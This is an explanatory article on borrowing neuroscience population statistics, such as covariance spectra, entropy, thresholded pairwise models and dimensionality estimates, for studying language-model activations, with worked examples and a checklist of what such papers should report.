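# Applying neuroscience's population statistics to the activations of artificial neural networks

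## Recorded neurons, network activations and the two ways of studying them

Neuroscientists who record many neurons at once describe their joint activity with statistical methods such as pairwise maximum-entropy models, noise-correlation analysis, dimensionality measures, representational similarity analysis, manifold capacity and information decomposition. Researchers can apply the same methods to an artificial neural network, such as the language model behind a chatbot, because it also consists of many simple elements, each of which produces a number for every input. These population-level methods describe the joint activity of many elements without specifying what any one element means. Much of the work on the insides of language models instead takes a feature-level approach, in which researchers look for single elements, or single directions in the space of activity, whose meaning a person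 can put into words, such as "active on French text". Researchers don't yet know whether population-level methods reveal structure that feature-level methods miss, and the answer depends a good deal on what "miss" means.

### From single cells to populations

Neurons communicate by spikes, brief and nearly identical pulses of voltage. For decades physiologists studied neurons one at a time, by placing a metal electrode beside a cell and counting its spikes while an animal saw, felt or did something. This work was based on the neuron doctrine, which *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* describes as the view that the single neuron is both the structural and the functional unit of the nervous system. On this view, each cell has a receptive field, the feature of the world that activates it, and finding that feature tells us what the cell does.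 The approach worked well in early visual cortex but less well in motor cortex, where cells' activity followed both high-level properties of a movement, such as its speed, and low-level ones, such as muscle force, and where the correlation between a cell's activity and the movement did not stay fixed.

A population recording captures the activity of many neurons in the same animal at the same time. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (Meshulam and Bialek, 2024) describes the two main techniques. One uses arrays or probes with hundreds of electrodes. Each electrode picks up several cells and each cell reaches several electrodes, so software has to work out which cell produced each spike, which is called spike sorting. The other uses a microscope to film neurons in animals with an added gene that makes the neurons fluoresce as calcium levels change. Imaging covers far more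 cells, but the calcium signal is a slow and indirect trace of the spikes. The number of neurons that electrodes can record at once doubled about every 7.4 years for decades and is now roughly 1,000, while imaging is approaching a million.

Better instruments partly explain the shift, and Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026), in *The geometry of cognition*, add a conceptual reason. Many neurons in higher brain areas show mixed selectivity, meaning that their firing depends on nonlinear combinations of several variables and that what it represents can change within a single trial. Their review describes a task in which a monkey feels a vibration on its fingertip, waits about three seconds, and compares it with a second vibration. Barak and colleagues found in 2010 that the population in prefrontal cortex preserved the first vibration's frequency throughout the wait, even though the activity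 pattern carrying it kept changing. A researcher following one cell could easily have concluded that the memory had faded. In 2019 Saxena and Cunningham named the new outlook the "neural population doctrine". According to *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024), such proposals rest on the interactions within a group of neurons, without which there would be little reason to study the group. Bayones and colleagues do not regard the single-cell approach as obsolete, and in many sensory areas the tuning of single cells is still among the clearest descriptions available.

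### Activation matrices, covariance and entropy

A unit is one measured variable in a network: a neuron, an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in a text), or an entry in a learned dictionary, described below. An activation is a unit's value for one input at one position, such as 0.7 on the word "Paris" in a particular sentence. An activation matrix is a table of these values with one row per input and one column per unit. For language models, a row usually stands for one token (a word or piece of a word), so passing 10,000 tokens through a layer of 4,096 units gives a 10,000 × 4,096 matrix. Each row is also a point in a space with one axis per unit. Neuroscientists call this point the population state.

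Covariance measures how far two units rise and fall together. It is the average product of their deviations from their own means, and a unit's covariance with itself is its variance. Take two units that each have variance 2.5 and whose covariance is 1.5. Their correlation is 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6, and their covariance matrix is

[ 2.5  1.5 ]
[ 1.5  2.5 ]

The eigenvalues of this matrix, 4 and 1, are the variances along two perpendicular directions. The variance is 4 along the direction in which both units rise together and 1 along the direction in which one rises while the other falls. The eigenvalues add up to 5, the total variance of the two units. For a whole layer, the list of eigenvalues is called the covariance spectrum. If a few eigenvalues are large and many are tiny, the layer's activity varies mostly along a few directions.

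Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable whose possible values have probabilities p, it is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A unit that is on for half of all inputs has an entropy of 1 bit. A unit that is on for one input in a hundred has about 0.08 bits, because guessing "off" is nearly always right. Two units that are each on half the time have a joint entropy of 2 bits if they are independent. If they always match, their joint entropy is 1 bit, and the 1-bit difference is their mutual information, the amount that either one reveals about the other. Mutual information measures dependence of any kind, including the nonlinear dependence that covariance misses. For example, if one unit's activation is distributed symmetrically around zero and a second unit is on whenever the first is far from zero in either direction, their covariance is zero but their mutual information is not. Estimating mutual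 information among many units takes a lot of data, because a hundred on/off units have 2¹⁰⁰ joint patterns, about 10³⁰, and any recording of a brain or a network will sample only a tiny fraction of them.

### Concepts as directions

Feature-level work on language models usually starts from the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that an activation vector h is approximately a sum of such directions w, each scaled by how strongly its concept f is present:

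h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Many units in trained networks are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so a researcher cannot match each column of the activation matrix to a single concept.

One cause of this is a harmless rotation. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, consider two features stored along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the unit axes. Both units then respond to both features, but no information is lost, and rotating the axes back restores one feature per unit. The covariance matrix above could arise this way from two unrelated features with variances 4 and 1. The correlation of 0.6 between the units would then come from the choice of axes, whereas the eigenvalues would be the same under any rotation. Anyone interpreting a correlation between two units therefore has to ask whether those axes are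 meaningful.

The other cause is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. Shi and colleagues analyze the smallest case, two features in a single unit, where the first pushes the activation to +1 and the second to −1. Suppose each feature is present on a fraction p of inputs, independently of the other. A decoder that reads a positive value as the first feature and a negative value as the second makes a mistake only when both are present and cancel out, which happens with probability p². At p = 0.05, that is one input in 400, and the decoder accounts for about 95% of each feature's variance. A purely linear decoder never exceeds 50%, however rare the features are. With three features in two dimensions, at 120 degrees to one another, the same kind of decoder recovers a feature exactly if it occurs alone, but all three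 at equal strength sum to zero, which the decoder can't distinguish from an input with no features. Superposition therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) demonstrated superposition in small networks and cautioned that it was very unclear what would carry over to real ones.

If features are sparse and overlapping, a method that assumes sparsity might recover them. This is the reasoning behind the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second and much simpler network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first. Researchers run a large body of text through the language model, keep that model fixed, and collect the activation vectors x from one layer. An encoder turns each vector into a much longer list of numbers z, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from the list:

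z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the size of the entries of z. Each entry of z is a latent, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction in activation space. The reconstruction term stops the encoder from producing sparse labels that lose the original activation, and the penalty stops it from using many small entries on every input (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the largest k entries. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used dictionaries 64 times as large as the activation vector, with 32 latents active at a time. They trace the idea to neuroscience, where Olshausen and Field used sparse coding in the 1990s to explain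 the receptive fields of cells in visual cortex. The distinction between population-level and feature-level methods therefore does not match the boundary between the two disciplines well.

To interpret a latent in a trained SAE, a researcher collects the inputs on which it is most active and describes what they share, or has a language model describe it. The description is a hypothesis, which the researcher can test by predicting where the latent will be active on new text. The researcher can also change the latent from z to z′ and observe how the model's output changes. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this by adding only W_dec(z′ − z) to the original activation. Replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction would also remove whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so the output would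 reflect both changes. One documented shortcoming of the method is that automatic descriptions can score about as well on a network with random weights as on a trained one (Heap and colleagues).

### What a list of features can leave out

This work usually produces a long list of latents, each with a description. The claim that such a list misses structure can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

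Descriptions of individual features can miss dependence between them. If one latent for legal language and another for Latin phrases were each active on 1% of tokens and were independent, both would be active on one token in 10,000. If the real figure is one in 200, they co-occur fifty times as often as chance predicts, but accurate descriptions of each latent would not show this. A single latent can also conceal dependence. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that when two features always occur together, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. The co-occurrence in the Latin example can be found by counting in the SAE's output, so a population-level method adds something here only if it goes beyond counting, for example by distinguishing a direct link between two latents from one that runs through a third.

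A list of sparse features can also miss the structure of a representation that is curved or has several dimensions, because no single direction captures it. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of fixed width. The model represents the number of characters so far in the current line along a curved, low-dimensional surface. Each sparse feature covers one piece of this surface, much as each place cell in the brain is active in one part of a room. Someone reading the list would find a separate feature for each range of counts, with no sign that the pieces join up.

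In the best-known example of this kind, activations for the days of the week lie around a circle in calendar order, but the circle may not be the continuous ring that many researchers have taken it to be. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days in the model Llama-3.1-8B and moved the activation around it at constant speed in an early layer. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. The paper then looked for anything that positions between the days might represent. Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart on the circle, but adding a clock time to the prompt shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy". Pushing the activation along the ring had almost no effect on the hour at which the model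 predicted a train would leave. The circular order is real, but the model seems to store nothing between the days, and seven separate features may be a better description than a ring. Bayones and colleagues ask for comparable evidence before a shape in brain activity is called a neural manifold. The shape should recur across sessions or splits of the data, have structure that a flat projection does not capture, and be shown to constrain the activity.

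Finally, the missing structure can be a property of the whole population. The standard example is capacity, meaning how many categories a simple readout can tell apart. Suppose one unit has activation 0 for cats, 1 for dogs and 2 for horses. A single threshold can separate cats or horses from the rest, but not dogs. If we add a second unit that is active only for dogs, a straight line can separate any of the three from the other two. The second unit changes how the three categories are arranged relative to one another, but a description of the direction for "cat" would be the same before and after. In a real layer, each category is a cloud of points rather than a single point, so the size and orientation of the clouds also matter. Feature-level methods look weakest under this meaning of missing structure, because capacity does not belong to any one feature. This meaning is also the least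 informative about what the network is computing.

### A brain and a network as objects of measurement

An artificial network is far easier to measure than a brain. Chris Olah lists the advantages in his essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Researchers can record every unit without noise, on as many inputs as they want, and can return later to find the same units unchanged. They can also read the weights, which set the strength of every connection, whereas a neuroscientist who mapped every connection in a brain would still not know how strong each one was or whether it excited or inhibited its target. They can easily switch a unit off or set it to a chosen value. And because everyone can study the same network, any group can check another's finding about a particular unit.

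These differences remove some of the reasons for which neuroscientists built their tools. Network researchers can record every unit, so they have little need for methods that infer the state of a whole area from a small sample of its cells. A network run without deliberate randomness gives identical activations each time it receives the same input, so there is no trial-to-trial noise to separate from the signal. Researchers can also look up the weight between two units instead of inferring a connection from correlated firing, and they can test a unit's causal effect by changing it instead of arguing from correlation. They therefore have to weigh population statistics against direct experiments that were never available for most brains.

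Lindsay (2022) points out in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that researchers can have every weight and activation of a network and still not have a satisfying account of how it does its task. This suggests that recording technology was never the only obstacle in neuroscience. A hundred on/off units have about 10³⁰ joint patterns, too many to observe in either a network or a cortex, so studying joint activity requires some form of statistical summary. Studying single units instead can also mislead. Lindsay cites several studies in which the sharpness of individual units' tuning mattered much less to a network's performance than the neuroscience literature would suggest, and sharper tuning sometimes went with worse performance.

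She proposes using networks to test analysis tools. She argues that complex systems are hard to understand but easy to find stories in, and that a tool that yields an appealing story about a brain may never be tested decisively. Networks allow such a test. The analysis should lead to a hypothesis about how the network works, and the hypothesis should predict the effect of some manipulation, which the researcher can carry out the same afternoon.

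## Preparing activations for a population analysis

Before computing a population statistic, a researcher has to decide what goes in the columns of the activation matrix, which tokens supply the rows, whether the order of the rows means anything, and how to rescale the values. These decisions can change the result, as in the example near the end of this section, where two ordinary thresholds turn a pair of units from weakly anticorrelated to perfectly correlated.

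### The unit

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one running vector per token, the residual stream, and each layer adds to it twice. The heads of an attention block first bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. The MLP expands the vector to three or four times its width, applies a nonlinear function, and shrinks the result back to the original width. A unit can be an MLP neuron (one entry of the expanded vector, after the nonlinearity), a coordinate of the residual stream, an attention head, or a latent of a sparse autoencoder trained on any of these.

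MLP neurons are the natural choice for statistics about single units or pairs. The nonlinearity acts on each entry separately, so rotating the axes just before it changes what the network computes. Axes with this property are called a privileged basis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how much the choice of basis matters in Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for the smallest set of units that preserves the model's choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are" when every other unit is fixed at its average. They needed about 100 times fewer MLP neurons than coordinates of the MLP's output, which is the same signal one matrix multiplication later. With a better method of scoring neurons, about 200 were enough, similar to the number of SAE latents needed.

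Khosla and Williams found similar evidence in image networks. In *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), they trained pairs of convolutional networks, matched units that responded similarly, and then gradually rotated the axes of one network. The match got steadily worse with rotation, even between networks with different architectures or training images. Separately trained networks thus arrive at partly the same axes, which Khosla and Williams suggest is due to the nonlinearity.

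The residual stream has no such nonlinearity. Everything that reads from it or writes to it does so through a matrix, and a matrix can absorb a rotation. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) gives the simplest case, a network of two matrices with any rotation O inserted between them:

f(x) = W₂W₁x = W₂O⁻¹OW₁x

The output is identical but every hidden unit is different, so there is no reason to expect an individual coordinate to mean anything.

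In practice the coordinates are not quite arbitrary. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found unusually large values in 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model. If the axes were arbitrary, the entries of a token's vector should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) of 3. The measured kurtosis was far above 3, and it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. The three researchers suspected the Adam optimizer, which scales each weight's update by that weight's own gradient history and so treats the axes as special. Caples and Neuhaus confirmed this in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, using a 12-million-parameter model. Its excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 when they trained it with Adam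 and stayed near 0 when they used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which treats all directions alike. Since the special coordinates come from the training method, their large values are a poor reason to read meaning into them.

How much the choice of axes matters depends on the statistic. A rotation preserves the distances and angles between rows, so it doesn't change the covariance spectrum or the dimensionality measures computed from it. It also doesn't change centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how far two systems agree on which inputs are similar. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares tables of distances between responses, is unchanged too if the distances are Euclidean. Many neuroscientists instead run RSA with correlation distance, which subtracts each row's average across units. That average depends on the axes, so rotation can change the result.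 Correlations between single units, pairwise maximum-entropy models and measures of synergy between particular units all change under rotation.

Standardising the columns can also make a result depend on the choice of axes when it otherwise wouldn't. The two units in the previous section, with variances of 2.5 and a covariance of 1.5, have a correlation matrix with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees first, the variances become 4 and 1 with no covariance, and standardising gives eigenvalues of 1 and 1, so the same data look evenly spread over two dimensions. A quick check for any analysis is to multiply the centred matrix by a random rotation, repeat every later step, and see whether the conclusion changes.

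An attention head writes a vector, so using heads as units means reducing each vector to a number. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, use its length:

a(h, t) = ‖ softmax(q K^⊤ / √d) V ‖₂

Here q is the head's query at token t, K and V hold the keys and values of the tokens it can attend to, and d is the head's dimension. The length does not depend on the choice of axes inside the head, and using it gives a few hundred or a thousand units instead of hundreds of thousands. But it discards the direction, which carries most of what the head communicates. A head that writes (3, 4) on one token and (−3, −4) on the next has an activation of 5 both times. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes the length as a simplification. It analyzes only pairs of heads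 because fully decomposing the joint information of all the units is intractable, even with so few.

SAE latents provide axes that someone has already tried to interpret, and because the latents are zero on most tokens, they divide naturally into on and off. However, they describe only an approximation of the network. Arora and colleagues point to the reconstruction error, concepts that split across several latents, and the resources needed to apply SAEs throughout a model's training. Splitting is a particular problem for population analysis because if one concept occupies three latents, the correlations among them partly reflect the size of the dictionary.

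### The sample

The rows can be the vectors for the last token of each text, the vectors for every token, or an average over each text. In a model that processes text from left to right, only the last token's vector can depend on the whole text. Using the last token also gives one row per text, so the rows are about as independent as the texts. However, it takes more computation than using every token, since 10,000 rows require 10,000 texts, and the result describes the network only at the ends of texts.

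Averaging over tokens also gives one row per text, but it hides brief activity. A unit with activation 5 on one token in a hundred and zero elsewhere has an average of 0.05. The average is also sensitive to the first token. In LLaMA2-7B, one coordinate has a value of about 2,550 on the first token of nearly every text, against a typical magnitude of 0.2. That value adds about 25 to the average for a 100-token text and about 255 for a 10-token text, so text length could be the largest source of variance in the averaged matrix.

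Using every token gives the most rows for the least computation, but neighbouring rows are not independent. They share a topic, a language and a style, and attention copies information from one position to the next. The usual correction replaces the number of rows n with an effective number N. Climate scientists have the same problem with successive measurements of rain, and *A global survey of diurnal offshore propagation of rainfall* uses this version:

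N = n (1 − r₁r₂) / (1 + r₁r₂)

Here r₁ is the correlation between the first unit's activation on one token and its activation on the next, and r₂ is the same for the second unit. For 10,000 tokens and r₁ = r₂ = 0.9,

N = 10,000 × (1 − 0.81) / (1 + 0.81) ≈ 1,050

The standard error of a correlation between two unrelated units is roughly 1/√N, so it is 0.010 if we count tokens but rises to 0.031 with the correct N. A measured correlation of 0.04 is then 1.3 standard errors from zero instead of four. Across a whole layer, a test that counts tokens would flag about half of the unrelated pairs when it should flag 5%.

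The formula uses only the correlation from one token to the next and assumes that dependence fades by a constant factor with each further token. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* describes a more general method that multiplies the two units' autocovariances at every lag and sums the products. The general method is probably better for text, because a document's topic lasts for hundreds of tokens and the short formula would therefore overestimate N.

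Brain imaging researchers have studied this problem closely. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, show that autocorrelation biases the standard error of a correlation and that the usual conversion to z-scores does not fix this. *Statistical approaches to temporal and spatial autocorrelation in resting-state functional connectivity*, a study of mouse brains, reports that a common correction, Bartlett's, is accurate only if the true correlation is zero and autocorrelation is similar everywhere. Afyouni and colleagues offer a formula that also works for nonzero correlations, but it assumes that autocorrelation stays the same over time. Language models violate this assumption. Lubana, Rager and Sai Sumedh R. (2025), in *Priors in Time*, found that activations change in character as a text goes on.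 They also raise this problem for SAEs, whose training objective treats tokens as independent.

A simpler solution is to treat the document as the independent observation. The researcher draws whole documents at random with replacement, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this a few hundred times to see how much the statistic varies. This requires no model of the autocorrelation and works for statistics that have no textbook formula for the standard error.

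### What plays the part of time

Many methods from neuroscience need a time axis, and a transformer has at least three candidates: tokens, training steps and layers. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues count each generated token as one time step and record 100 steps per prompt. They want to measure the dependence between neighbouring tokens, which was a nuisance in the previous calculation. They also repeat the analysis on successive training checkpoints of Pythia-1B to see when the pattern they find in trained models first appears.

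In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) treat a model's layers as its time axis. They recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B before the attention block and before the MLP in each of its 32 layers, which gives 64 "time steps" for each of 4,096 coordinates. The inputs were passages of 100 to 500 characters from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and they kept only the last token's activations. They then examined, as a neuroscientist might with a recording from motor cortex, how smoothly each coordinate changes, whether its path has a regular shape, and whether the system returns to that path after a perturbation.

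Each unit changed smoothly from one step to the next. Across 1,000 passages, the correlation between its values at consecutive steps was above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and rose with depth. We should expect this continuity along any axis, because each block adds its output to what is already there. The paper treats it as unexpected, since the axes of the residual stream should be arbitrary. If the addition is uncorrelated with the existing value and its standard deviation is three quarters as large, the correlation is 1/√(1 + 0.75²) = 0.8.

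Mutual information between successive steps fell sharply in the early layers while the correlations rose. Fernando and Guitchounts interpret this as a shift from complicated nonlinear relationships to simpler linear ones. But the fall in mutual information may come from their published formula, which adds up probability densities without multiplying by the spacing of the points. Such a sum shrinks when activations grow, as they do here, even if the dependence between steps stays the same.

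To study the shape of each unit's path, they plotted its activation on the horizontal axis and its rate of change from layer to layer on the vertical axis. On average the path made 10.74 rotations over the 64 steps, compared with about zero when they shuffled the order of the layers. They say the paths resemble unstable periodic orbits. However, almost any fluctuating quantity will loop in such a plot, because the path moves right whenever the rate of change is positive and left whenever it is negative. Shuffling the layers destroys all continuity, so the comparison only confirms that the order of the layers matters. A random walk with the same step sizes would be a more demanding baseline.

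The last experiment intervened on the residual stream, replacing it at various depths with each point in a grid (typically ten by ten). The grid lay on the plane spanned by the two directions with the most variance across all layers and passages. Replacements at layers 7, 15 and 23 tended to drift back towards the original path, while those at layers 0 and 31 often ended far from it. The paper calls this drift back "attractor-like". Its abstract and discussion place it in the lower layers, although the results section reports the best recovery at the middle depths.

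This finding is the most interesting because it comes from changing the network and observing the effect, but it is hard to interpret. The paths come from a single prompt. Each replacement also erased everything outside the two-dimensional plane, and according to the paper, the model might respond differently to subtler changes. The concept of an attractor is also hard to apply here, because in the standard theory an attractor is a state that a system approaches as it applies the same rule repeatedly, while a transformer applies different weights at every layer and then stops. A fair description of the result, which doesn't require the idea of time, is that later layers partly correct a disturbance.

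### Very large values, centring and thresholds

A few entries of the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found at most four of them among roughly 40,000 activations in a layer of LLaMA2-7B. They always occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. Their values are nearly constant across texts. The largest averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. Setting the four to zero destroyed the model's ability to predict text, while setting them to their averages barely affected it.

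Constants this large can dominate a covariance matrix. Suppose one row in 1,000 is a first token, with values of 2,557 and −1,507 in the two coordinates, and every coordinate otherwise has a standard deviation of 0.5. That row gives the two coordinates a combined variance of about 8,800, whereas all 4,096 coordinates have a total variance of about 1,000 without it. It also gives the two coordinates a correlation of almost exactly −1, even if they are unrelated on the other 999 tokens. A single direction then accounts for most of the variance, which lowers the measures of dimensionality covered in the next section.

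The affected tokens differ between models. In LLaMA2-13B only the first token of each text is affected, so dropping its row is enough. In Mixtral-8x7B words such as "and" and "of" are affected too. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that in several Llama and Qwen models, one or two early blocks create the values and a few late blocks cancel them. One token per text could therefore make a curve of dimensionality against depth dip in the middle of a network.

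It isn't clear whether future models will have the problem. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed the values without loss of performance by changing how the network normalises its activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that small models given a separate, protected channel for their answers developed the same outliers inside it. For now it is safest to check the largest entries of every matrix first. Removing the affected rows from the analysis is harmless, unlike setting the values to zero inside the running model. Removing those rows still leaves the coordinates that are moderately large on many tokens, which Sun, Chen and colleagues found to be a separate set.

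The next step is to centre the data by subtracting each column's average. Without this, the leading direction may point from zero to the average activation. Standardising also divides each column by its standard deviation. This makes sense if the units have no common scale, as with heads of different sizes. However, it gives a nearly silent unit the same weight as a very active one, and it makes the spectrum depend on the choice of axes.

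Pairwise maximum-entropy models usually also require converting each activation to on or off, because the standard version describes units with only those two states. Masuda, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *Energy landscape analysis based on the Ising model*, describe the usual practice in brain imaging. A unit counts as on when its activation is at or above a threshold, commonly the unit's median activation, or its mean if the distribution is not too skewed. They call the threshold arbitrary and recommend repeating the analysis over a range of values. Some studies have checked that their models still fit well when units are on between about 30% and 70% of the time.

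Activations in language models are often very skewed, and then the choice between median and mean is far from innocent. Take two units recorded on ten tokens:

Unit A: 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 3.0, 4.0

Unit B: 0.8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 4.0, 3.0

Both have a median of 0.55 and a mean of 1.06.

| Threshold | Tokens with A on | Tokens with B on | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
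| None (original values) | – | – | 0.89 |
| Median, 0.55 | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 1, 2, 3, 9, 10 | −0.20 |
| Mean, 1.06 | 9, 10 | 9, 10 | 1.00 |

The two units are strongly active at the same time and otherwise slightly opposed. The correlation at the mean threshold reflects their shared strong activity, while the correlation at the median threshold mostly reflects the slight opposition. Both are correct, but a paper that reported only one would mislead. Thresholding has a milder effect on normally distributed activations, for which a correlation of 0.6 becomes (2/π) arcsin 0.6 ≈ 0.41 at the median threshold.

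SAE latents need a different rule. A latent that is zero on 99% of tokens has a median of zero, so "at or above the median" would count it as always on. Counting a latent as on only when it is greater than zero avoids this, but most latents are then on far less than 30% of the time, which is outside the range that the imaging studies checked.

### What a paper should report

Another group can repeat a population analysis only if the paper gives the following:

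- the model, the checkpoint, the layer and the exact point of recording, including whether it lies before or after normalisation and before or after the nonlinearity;
- the definition of a unit, with the formula if it is a summary such as a length, or the particular dictionary if it is an SAE latent;
- whether the result changes when the analysis is repeated after a random rotation of the axes;
- the texts, their number and lengths, and which token positions were kept, with a note on the first token and on any special token that marks the start of a text;
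- the number of rows, the effective number, and the method of getting from one to the other;
- what counts as time, if anything does, and what exactly the baseline shuffles;
- the largest activations in the matrix and what was done about them;
- the centring and scaling, in the order applied;
- for on/off data, the threshold for each unit, the fraction of rows on which units are on, and the results at several other thresholds.

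## Measuring how many dimensions a representation uses

The activations of a layer with 4,096 units may vary along a handful of directions or along thousands. Researchers measure this in three main ways. They compute an effective number of directions from the covariance spectrum, fit a curve to how fast the spectrum falls, or infer a dimension from the distances between neighbouring points. The results often disagree because the methods estimate different quantities.

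### Counting directions by their variance

The participation ratio (PR) is the squared sum of the covariance eigenvalues λ divided by the sum of their squares:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is D. The eigenvalues 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 sum to 8 and their squares sum to 20, so the ratio is 64/20 = 3.2. One eigenvalue of 100 and a hundred eigenvalues of 1 sum to 200 and their squares sum to 10,100, so the ratio is 40,000/10,100, or about 4, even though 101 directions are in use and the hundred small ones together carry half the variance.

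*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) explains why people want a soft count of dimensions. The matrix's rank counts every nonzero eigenvalue, so it rises by one whenever a tiny eigenvalue appears, while the participation ratio barely changes. The paper also cites a rule of thumb that if the ratio is n, the top n directions typically explain 70–80% of the variance. The second example is an exception, since its top four directions explain only 52%.

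Two other counts are common. One is the number of directions needed to explain 99% of the variance. The other is the effective rank, also called RankMe, which treats each eigenvalue's share of the variance as a probability p and takes the exponential of the entropy, exp(−Σ p ln p). The four counts agree roughly on the first spectrum and not at all on the second:

| Measure | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 100 and a hundred 1s |
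|---|---|---|
| Rank | 5 | 101 |
| Directions for 99% of variance | 5 | 99 |
| Effective rank | 4 | 20 |
| Participation ratio | 3.2 | 4.0 |

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) explains the gap between the last two rows by noting that entropy is more sensitive to a long tail of small eigenvalues than a ratio based on squares. The name "effective rank" does not identify a single formula, because some authors use singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. With singular values, the second spectrum has an effective rank of 89 instead of 20.

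### How fast the spectrum falls

In many networks the eigenvalues, sorted from largest to smallest, roughly follow a power law:

λᵢ ∝ i^(−α)

*Logic Before Language* (2026) fits a power law to the covariance eigenvalues to estimate the exponent α, which is the steepness of the line on a plot of log eigenvalue against log rank. With α = 1, the tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the largest, and with α = 2, it is a hundredth. For a layer of 4,096 units, α = 1 implies a participation ratio of about 48, and α = 2 implies 2.5.

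Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) note in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* that an advantage of the exponent is that it does not depend on the width of the layer. The counts grow with width, so a wider model can look higher-dimensional even if its spectrum falls at the same rate. With α = 1, for example, a layer of 768 units has a participation ratio of about 32, and a wider layer has a higher one. However, the exponent is meaningful only if the log-log plot is fairly straight. The spectrum with one eigenvalue of 100 and a hundred eigenvalues of 1 drops sharply and then stays flat, so its fitted slope depends mostly on which eigenvalues the researcher includes. A paper that reports α should therefore give the range of the fit and show the plot.

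### Distances between neighbours

Neuroscientists distinguish the intrinsic dimension of a set of points, which is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point in it, from its embedding dimension, which is the number of linear directions it spans. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of one, because an angle locates any point on it, and an embedding dimension of two. A wire bent through 50 linear directions also has an intrinsic dimension of one, but its embedding dimension is 50. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) develops this distinction.

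The most popular estimator of intrinsic dimension, TwoNN, uses each point's two nearest neighbours. In d dimensions the number of points within a distance r grows as r^d, so doubling the radius takes in twice as many points on a line but 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions. In high dimensions a point's second neighbour is therefore hardly further away than its first. Let μ be the second distance divided by the first. If the points have roughly constant density out to the second neighbour, the probability that μ exceeds x is x^(−d). The average of ln μ is then 1/d, which gives the estimate

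d = 1 / mean(ln μ)

Suppose five points have ratios of 1.02, 1.05, 1.08, 1.10 and 1.20. Their logarithms average 0.085, and the reciprocal of that average gives an estimate of about 12 dimensions. The median ratio would be 2 on a line and 1.035 in 20 dimensions. Duplicate texts make the distance to the nearest neighbor zero, so a researcher has to remove them before computing the ratios.

Several variants of this estimate exist. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) plots −ln(1 − F) against ln μ, where F is the fraction of points with a ratio at or below μ, and uses the slope of a line fitted through the origin. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) averages log ratios over 20 neighbours. Its points come from only 50 maths questions, with up to 30 tokens each, so many of a point's neighbours may be tokens from the same answer, and the estimate may partly describe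 the path of single answers. GRIDE compares the distance to a point's 2k-th nearest neighbour with the distance to its k-th. The estimate reflects noise when k is small and is distorted by the surface's curvature when k is large, so the usual advice is to choose k from a range where the estimate stays roughly constant.

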